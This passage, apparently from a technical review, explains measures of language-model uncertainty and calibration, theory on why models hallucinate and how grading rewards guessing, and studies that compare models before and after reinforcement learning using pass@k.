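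Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues proposed a measure of uncertainty about the claim alone in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sample several answers to the same question and use a language model to judge whether each pair of answers means the same thing, in the sense that each implies the other. Answers with the same meaning go into one group, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

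$$SE = -\sum_k P(g_k)\log_2 P(g_k)$$

where $P(g_k)$ is the share of the probability, or of the samples, in group $k$. The four replies about Australia have an entropy of 1.90 bits as pieces of text. They form two groups, Canberra with 85% and Sydney with 15%, so the semantic entropy is only 0.61 bits. If the replies had the same four probabilities but named four different cities, both figures would be 1.90.

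A simpler measure is agreement among samples, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. It doesn't need probabilities, which some companies don't release. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) points out a similar theory of human confidence, in which people feel surer when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

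Agreement between repeated answers can help detect some errors but miss others, as two small tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show. When asked three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, so low agreement would have been a good warning. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, but the right answer is 1. Because the ten answers took only two values, agreement was at least 50% on a question the model never got right. Semantic entropy has the same limitation, because both measures detect unstable answers and a model that has learned a mistake well can repeat it very consistently.

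### Asking the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues took another approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question with its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

where the two probabilities on the right belong to the tokens that could come next. This mostly avoids the wording problem, because the reply is a single word however many ways there are to phrase the answer. But judging an answer is a separate task from producing one, and a model's competence at the two can differ. A model that is good at geography and bad at checking geography could still give a poor $P(\text{True})$.

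Stated confidence is what the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is, either as a number or in words such as "probably". The number has a token probability, like any other text. A model might write "90%" with a probability of 60% and "80%" with a probability of 30%. It could also assign option A a probability of 83% and then write that it is 95% sure of that answer. Testing whether stated numbers depend on anything inside the network that tracks correctness requires experiments on the network itself.

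Dai found that asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 substantially changes how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, because models tend to give round numbers (cited in Cacioli, 2026, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*).

Another way to measure confidence is to look at what a model does after answering. Steyvers and Peters describe a similar method with rats, which can't state a number but will wait longer for a food reward after a decision they are more likely to have got right. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions and, after most of the answers, asked whether the model wanted to keep or withdraw what it had said. The measure is a difference between two rates:

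$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 got every question right on four of the six tasks, yet it withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on the tasks that allowed withdrawal. Cacioli suggests that its long chain of thought makes it cautious, but Qwen 80B Think also writes a long chain of thought and was one of the five models that kept almost all their answers.

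Cacioli also found that the most accurate models were often poor at choosing which answers to withdraw. GLM-5 ranked first on accuracy and ninth on $\Delta$, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked ninth on accuracy and first on $\Delta$, with an average of 39 points. These rankings are uncertain because Cacioli ran each model only once and accurate models make few mistakes to measure. Sonnet's highest $\Delta$, 93 points, came from a task where it got only two of 88 questions wrong. R1's result is more reliable because the model withdrew nearly all its answers, including hundreds of correct ones.

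### Calibration and discrimination

To check a confidence measure, researchers compare it with how often the answers are right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

In practice there are seldom enough answers at exactly 83% to check this, so researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

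$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m - c_m \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, $a_m$ is the share of that group's answers that are right, and $c_m$ is the group's average confidence. An ECE of 0 is best.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

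$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A model that always says 50% gets 0.25 however many answers are right.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance.

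Suppose two models each answer ten questions. Model E gets 8 right and assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model F gets 5 right, and assigns 90% to those and 70% to the other 5. Both average 80% confidence.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.25 |

E gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right, so its gap is zero. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. F's gap is 0.1 on its right answers and 0.7 on its wrong ones. Half of F's answers are right, so its average gap is 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.4. E's Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, and F's is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.25.

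Any model can match E's perfect calibration by stating its average accuracy every time, which requires no judgement about any particular answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the work by Kalai and colleagues, argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that has learned no Māori can reply "I don't know" to every question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out which of its answers to trust.

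F's numbers are badly calibrated, but someone using F could throw out every answer below 80% and keep only right answers. They could also fix the calibration by reading 90% as 100% and 70% as 0%, which would bring both the ECE and the Brier score to 0. No such relabelling would improve E. But someone who has to act on all ten answers and can't check any would do better with E.

ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. If all ten of F's answers go into one group, their average confidence is 80% and their accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.3 instead of 0.4. Overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others cancel out inside a wide group.

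The Brier score combines several things, and you can separate them if every answer in a group has the same confidence:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(c_m - a_m)^2 - \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(a_m - a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the model's overall accuracy. The first sum penalizes bad calibration, the second rewards discrimination, and the last term depends only on accuracy. The formula gives 0 − 0 + 0.16 for E and 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 for F. F's poor calibration and perfect discrimination cancel, so E's better Brier score comes entirely from getting more answers right.

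Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, was overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.778.

AUROC has a weakness too, because it tends to rise with competence. When a model is good at a task, its wrong answers are often easy to spot because they are on questions where the evidence was obviously weak. Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, have a measure called meta-d′ that accounts for this.

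Meta-d′ builds on d′, an ordinary measure of skill. Suppose a model has to label statements as true or false. Then d′ is $z(h) - z(f)$, where $h$ is the share of true statements that it labels true, $f$ is the share of false statements that it labels true, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If $h$ is 84% and $f$ is 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. The researcher then measures how well the model's confidence separates its right labels from its wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce that much separation if confidence used all the information behind the labels.

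If a model has a d′ of 2 but a meta-d′ of 1, its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to express this gap, the ratio meta-d′/d′ (here 0.5) and the difference meta-d′ − d′ (here −1). Meta-d′ assumes that the evidence follows bell curves, and researchers have proposed newer measures from information theory that depend less on this assumption.

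### Sorting answers by correctness and confidence

Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, put correctness and confidence into one scheme, K-(CSA)², which stands for "Knowledge Categorization using Correctness And Confidence via Sampling". They ask a model each question seven times. The first time, the software always picks the most probable token, and the other six times it samples at random. The seven answers place the question in one of six categories:

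| Category | First answer | Six sampled answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right | All right | 6 |
| Maybe known | Right | Some wrong | 5 |
| Weakly known | Wrong | At least one right | 4 |
| Unconfident unknown | Wrong | All wrong and different | 3 |
| May-confident unknown | Wrong | All wrong, some the same | 2 |
| Confident unknown | Wrong | All wrong and the same | 1 |

Fang and Tang measure confidence in wrong answers by how much a model's samples agree. If a model names Saturn as the largest planet in all seven samples, the question is a confident unknown. If it names Saturn, Mars, Venus, Earth and other planets but never Jupiter, the question is an unconfident unknown. Fang and Tang consider the first case worse because the mistake is settled.

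They also calculate a category score, the average weight over all questions. If 60% of questions are highly known to a model and 40% are maybe known, its score is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6.

They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 3,000 questions from HaluEval, a set for studying false answers. The more accurate models had fewer questions in the three uncertain categories in the middle of the table, as expected, but they had more confident unknowns. So the more competent models were also more consistent when they were wrong. Fang and Tang saw a related pattern in two small models, Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-2.8b, at several points during pre-training. Accuracy rose steadily, but the category score fell at first and only later recovered.

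Adding a passage that contained the necessary fact to the prompt made the models more consistent, but the share of confident unknowns stayed high. The models may not have used the passage. The scoring could also explain the result, because it counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. A model that gives a correct answer seven times in slightly different words from the reference would be counted as a confident unknown.

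The category score also gives some odd results. A question counts as known if any one of seven answers is right, so on a four-option test, about 87% of questions would count as known for a model guessing at random. A model whose questions are all weakly known scores 4, although its first answer is always wrong, while a model whose questions are half highly known and half confident unknown scores 3.5. The six categories are more useful than the single score because they separate confidence from competence.

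### Why a calibrated base model makes mistakes

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model produces, and they argue that pre-training leads to hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors. Their argument extends an earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

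Suppose every plausible statement belongs either to a set $V$ of valid statements or to a set $W$ of wrong ones, and real text contains only valid statements. Now consider an easier job than writing, which is labelling statements as valid or wrong. Half of the statements come from real text, and half come at random from $W$. Any language model can do this job if you label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|W|$, where $|W|$ is the number of wrong statements, and wrong otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

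$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{label}} - \frac{|V|}{|W|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes a wrong statement, and $\text{err}_{\text{label}}$ is the share of labels it gets wrong. The fraction $|V|/|W|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

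The proof considers the two ways to get a label wrong. If the model's probability for a wrong statement is above the threshold, the model will write that statement more often than once in $|W|$ attempts. If its probability for a valid statement is below the threshold, real text contains a statement that the model gives low probability. A model with $\delta = 0$ gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as real text does. The valid statements among them can have a total probability of at most $|V|/|W|$, so the rest must go to wrong statements.

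Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model's training text includes the birthdays of 800 of them. There are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. To match real text, the model should give 20% of its probability to statements about the 200 people whose birthdays are missing from its training text. Nothing in that text shows which dates are right, so the model spreads the 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each person. It then writes a false birthday 19.9% of the time, and the formula gives a minimum of 19.7%.

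The model could avoid every error by never mentioning those 200 people. It would then put 100% of its probability on statements that make up only 80% of real text, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the formula would allow an error rate of 0. But it would predict badly, receiving an enormous penalty whenever new text mentioned one of the 200.

Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ isn't zero, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would reduce the training penalty. Pre-training should therefore leave $\delta$ small. A small $\delta$ is a weaker form of calibration than a low ECE, because it concerns only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2023 OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

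We can estimate how many facts are missing from a training set without having a list of them. Alan Turing worked out that the share of observations that have appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the amount of data grows, so the guaranteed minimum in this example is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in the data.

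A model can make errors because it lacks facts or because it is unsuited to the task. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" can be hard because the network receives the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters don't arrive separately. DeepSeek R1 counts the Ds reliably because it first spells out the word in its chain of thought. It can find the answer with a different procedure and without any new facts.

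Under this argument, a language model can still avoid making things up. For example, a program with a list of questions and answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model with no errors can't be calibrated in their sense, because it no longer reproduces the distribution of real text. So training that reduces errors after pre-training has to move the model away from that distribution.

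### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pre-training, partly to remove such errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests for the errors that remain. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Of ten popular tests they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know".

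Steyvers and Peters similarly argue that people's apparent overconfidence can be the best strategy given the rewards. For example, a student who answers every exam question, guessing when unsure, may still know which answers are guesses.

OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The grader marks each response as right, wrong or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). The first three columns show OpenAI's figures. The last two show the score per 100 questions with 1 or 3 points deducted for each wrong answer.

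| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate across all questions, but when it gives an answer, it is right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two models have nearly the same competence on the test, but o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored higher by never answering if each error had lost it a point, though neither model was told of such a penalty.

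Kalai and colleagues want tests to include a penalty and to state it in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average. That is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. A tester can then compare the model's choices at different penalties without asking it to state its confidence as a number or sorting out different wordings of the same answer. Several exams for people have used penalties like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

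The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. The gain at a penalty of zero came from a slightly different method, in which the model chose the better of its two answers, because withholding an answer makes no sense when errors carry no penalty.

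All four models were overconfident in the same experiment. When the question stated a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points for an error, each model without the extra step scored below zero, worse than if it had never answered. The models withheld more answers as the penalty rose, but not enough. This experiment tests how models act on stated penalties, and a model could fail it even if its token probabilities were well calibrated.

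Critics have questioned how much the theory matters in practice. Bhavsar, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate?*, a post for the evaluation company Galileo, accepts the mathematics but argues that developers already get around the limits by having models look things up and write a chain of thought. Kalai and colleagues reply in their paper that looking things up doesn't change the incentive, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Looking things up also doesn't help with counting letters. Both sides could be right, because a model that can search will face fewer questions it can't answer, and the incentive matters only for those questions.

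It is also difficult to define a falsehood. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the original framework by Kalai and Vempala does not define truth independently of the training source. A fact is whatever that source could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version lets $V$ be any set of valid statements, which is closer to the ordinary meaning, but it still assumes that the training text has no errors and that each statement is either valid or wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that this leaves out degrees of error and ambiguous questions.

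The weakest part of the argument is the claim that grading makes errors persist. The calculation shows that guessing raises scores under ordinary grading, but not how much of a real model's guessing comes from that. OpenAI says that tests don't directly cause hallucinations but influence which models developers choose to build. Steyvers and Peters cite research by Zhou and colleagues that suggests a competing explanation, which is that preference training is responsible because people tend to prefer answers that don't express doubt. If so, changing the tests would leave part of the problem in place. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older model, so at least one developer has accepted slightly lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors.

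## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually raises a model's score, and researchers can look for the reason by testing the same model before and after it. Both versions have had the same pre-training, so any real difference between them comes from the training in between. The meaning of that difference is less clear. If a model's score on a mathematics test rises from 10% to 20%, the model may now solve problems it could not solve before, or it may reliably solve some problems that it used to solve once in ten attempts. It may also have learned only to put its answer in the place the checker reads.

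### Counting attempts with pass@k

One attempt per question can't separate these cases, so researchers allow many. They count a problem as solved if any of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and the chance of that is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 10%, its pass@4 is 34% and its pass@32 is about 97%, because the chance of failing 32 times in a row is about 3%.

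Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers would contain at least one correct answer. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this estimator in 2021 for models that write code:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Each bracketed term is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers from the total written above $k$. If one of ten answers is right, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 126 of them include the right one, so the estimated pass@5 is 50%. Treating $p$ as 10% would give 41%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator's errors cancel out over many repetitions.

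A model's pass@k on a test is an average over the problems, and it depends on how the model's successes are spread across them. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt on 80 of 100 problems and no chance on the other 20. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 50 problems and no chance on the other 50.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
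| Base model | 8% | 28% | 65% | 77% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better at one attempt, and the base model is ahead from ten attempts on.

Researchers use pass@32 to measure what a model is able to solve, but a high score is little use to someone who can't tell which of the 32 answers is right. The metric also counts lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. Luck matters less for code, because a wrong program rarely passes a whole set of tests.

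### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on checkable rewards. For mathematics, it used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On all six mathematics tests, the trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. Even a trained model that was nearly 30% ahead with one attempt fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The same happened with code and with problems that include images, although the starting models for those had already had some fine-tuning.

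Yue and colleagues also tracked a training run of their own, during which pass@1 on the practice problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve problems it could already get right, but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

To check whether the base models were just guessing, the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model solved, those it got right in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. So luck doesn't explain the base models' results, at least on the problems they checked.

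Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is weaker. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability. It was low, which suggests that the base model could easily have produced those answers. But they measured it for only two problems, and perplexity, like length-normalised probability, can be low even when one step is very unlikely, if there are many easy tokens.

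Distillation, which means fine-tuning on chains of thought written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$ tested. The stronger model's text can contain steps that the smaller model would never have generated.

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain the narrower range. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The higher temperature helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large $k$. Sampling 32 answers per practice question instead of 8 also helped slightly.

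Yue and colleagues tested the methods of early 2025 and left open whether much longer training would let the trained model overtake the base model. Their conclusion that the base model could already solve a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so it would solve any problem with enough attempts. They acknowledge this, and point out that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

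### Learning to combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. They used 24 functions that change one string of characters into another. The model first learned the functions one at a time, without seeing them combined, so the researchers knew which skills it had.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same design. One function, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another, G, adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Starting from 48210, F gives 82104, and applying G to that gives 12104. A model can be perfect at F and at G separately and still fail when it has to apply one after the other, because it must keep track of the intermediate string.

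After reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' model could combine functions in ways it had not seen. They also report that the ability carried over to a second task on which the model had never practised combinations, as long as it had already learned that task's separate skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced neither result. A summary posted alongside *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, apparently by its authors, addresses the pass@k argument by claiming that the gap between the models may shrink on easy problems but widens on hard ones.

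This counts as reasoning capacity because the model had not learned the combinations beforehand. A sceptic could reply that pre-training on worked solutions had already taught the model to do one step after another, so reinforcement learning only made it apply that habit to strings. But if the habit had been ready to use, training on the same data by prediction should also have brought it out.

Other studies of combined skills have had mixed results:

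- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two separate mathematical skills often got more than 69% of problems right on each, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, and that the reverse transfer is much weaker.
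- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-weight model to write programs that simulate moving objects and boxes, with 1,000 problems for each of six skills. Its success rate on the practice problems jumped suddenly near step 200. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had only practised separately, but almost none that needed a new kind of solution.

Differences in what the models practised explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for combining skills, while the models in *OMEGA* practised the skills separately. The simulation programs don't fit this explanation. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that code is easier to combine because a program can contain both parts, whereas a mathematical proof may need a new idea to connect them.

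*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions as well as their correctness. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, the models solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in this training, and used expression structures that had not come up in it. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before long chains in which each result feeds into the next step. Pass@k would not have shown this, because it treats all correct expressions alike.

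### A chess model with a known history

Researchers rarely know everything in an ordinary language model's pre-training data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training their own models only on chess. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, and pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on games that people had played online. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations, as a chain of thought made of chess moves, before choosing a move.

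During reinforcement learning, the models practised on chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if they got every move in the solution right. The pre-training games, the 156,000 practice puzzles and the 1,480 test puzzles shared no board positions, so the models never saw a test position in training.

Shen and colleagues ran 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights. Pass@1 rose in every run and kept rising with more practice. Pass@16 rose sharply at first in the smallest of these models, but in the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same computing on more pre-training often raised pass@16 by more than reinforcement learning did. These results, from models whose entire training history is known, are similar to what Yue and colleagues found.

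Pre-training also predicted how well reinforcement learning would work. Shen and colleagues describe the pass@1 that a model reaches as

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the model's average penalty on unseen games after pre-training, $N$ is its number of weights, $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens, $C$ is the computing used for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The first term sets the level, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in practice. Models that predicted human games better also solved more puzzles after practice, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of practice. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. For these models, then, pre-training affects how much a model gains from the same practice.

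They also looked at how the probabilities of individual moves changed. If reinforcement learning only sharpened what was there, it would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(a)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

With $\alpha = 2$, move probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. Sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so it can't make a low-ranked move the most likely one. The actual changes fitted this formula only moderately well and varied a lot between positions.

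On easy puzzles, practice mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. As puzzles got harder, practice more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that was already the model's most likely choice. The first change makes the model more likely to solve a puzzle within 16 attempts and the second makes it less likely, which would explain why pass@16 hardly moved. The second change also makes the model more confident in wrong answers.

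The climbing moves are evidence against pure sharpening, but they don't prove that the model lacked the ability before reinforcement learning. A move with a 4% probability would turn up within 16 attempts about half the time, and one with a 1% probability would turn up within 256 attempts 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues measured changes from the fine-tuned model, not the base model, so fine-tuning could already have made some moves likely enough to turn up in sampling.

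To see whether the results extend beyond chess, they pre-trained a 1-billion-weight language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 versions during pre-training, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then trained each with reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Better pre-training again predicted higher scores after reinforcement learning and faster improvement. This experiment measured only pass@1, so it supports the formula but can't show whether the flat pass@16 or the split between easy and hard puzzles also occurs in mathematics.

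### Small changes with large effects

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues tested whether a model already had the ability to solve individual problems before reinforcement learning. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always picking the most probable token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

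| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, and had nearly a one-in-four chance on a single attempt. So the training mostly made the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve. But these are school-level problems and the model had specialised in mathematics, so we would most expect the base model to have the ability already in this case. We can't infer anything from this result about problems that the base model solves once in a million attempts.

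Du and colleagues also tested another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a strict score that required the right answer in the right format and a lenient score that ignored the format. After a short period of training, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, largely because the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%. The lenient score changed much less. Over another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. If they had used only the strict score, the early change in format would have looked like an improvement in mathematics.

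The beginning of an answer can matter as much as its format. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest, without changing its weights. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was the word "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, close to that of its trained counterpart.

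Wang and colleagues chose these openings without using any correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to produce, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 practice problems with each opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most with one another. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the chosen opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. In both cases, the base and trained models' probabilities differed most in the first two tokens.

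The effect came from the training data. In the last part of Olmo's pre-training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the training on a smaller scale. Accuracy on MATH-500 when answers started with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, almost the same as with "Okay". The model had learned to associate careful working with the word that began the examples, whatever that word was.

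This also complicates the term "base model". Olmo's pre-training data included worked reasoning written by other models, so its base version had already been trained on text much like what reinforcement learning encourages. Reinforcement learning might have much less to bring out in a base model trained only on older web text.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a response's opening word, using Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, which is about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

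They then built a mixed decoder that compares the two models' most probable tokens at each step. If the tokens match, it samples from the base model, and if they differ, it uses the trained model's token. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and pass@1 reached 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Most of these tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut its accuracy to 4.5%. So the trained model's advantage depends on what it does at particular points in a solution, which this simple rule couldn't imitate.

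With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. The mixed decoder solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. So the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. The mixed decoder's answers were also more varied than the trained model's, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this variety caused its lead, or that the base model couldn't have produced any of the solutions.

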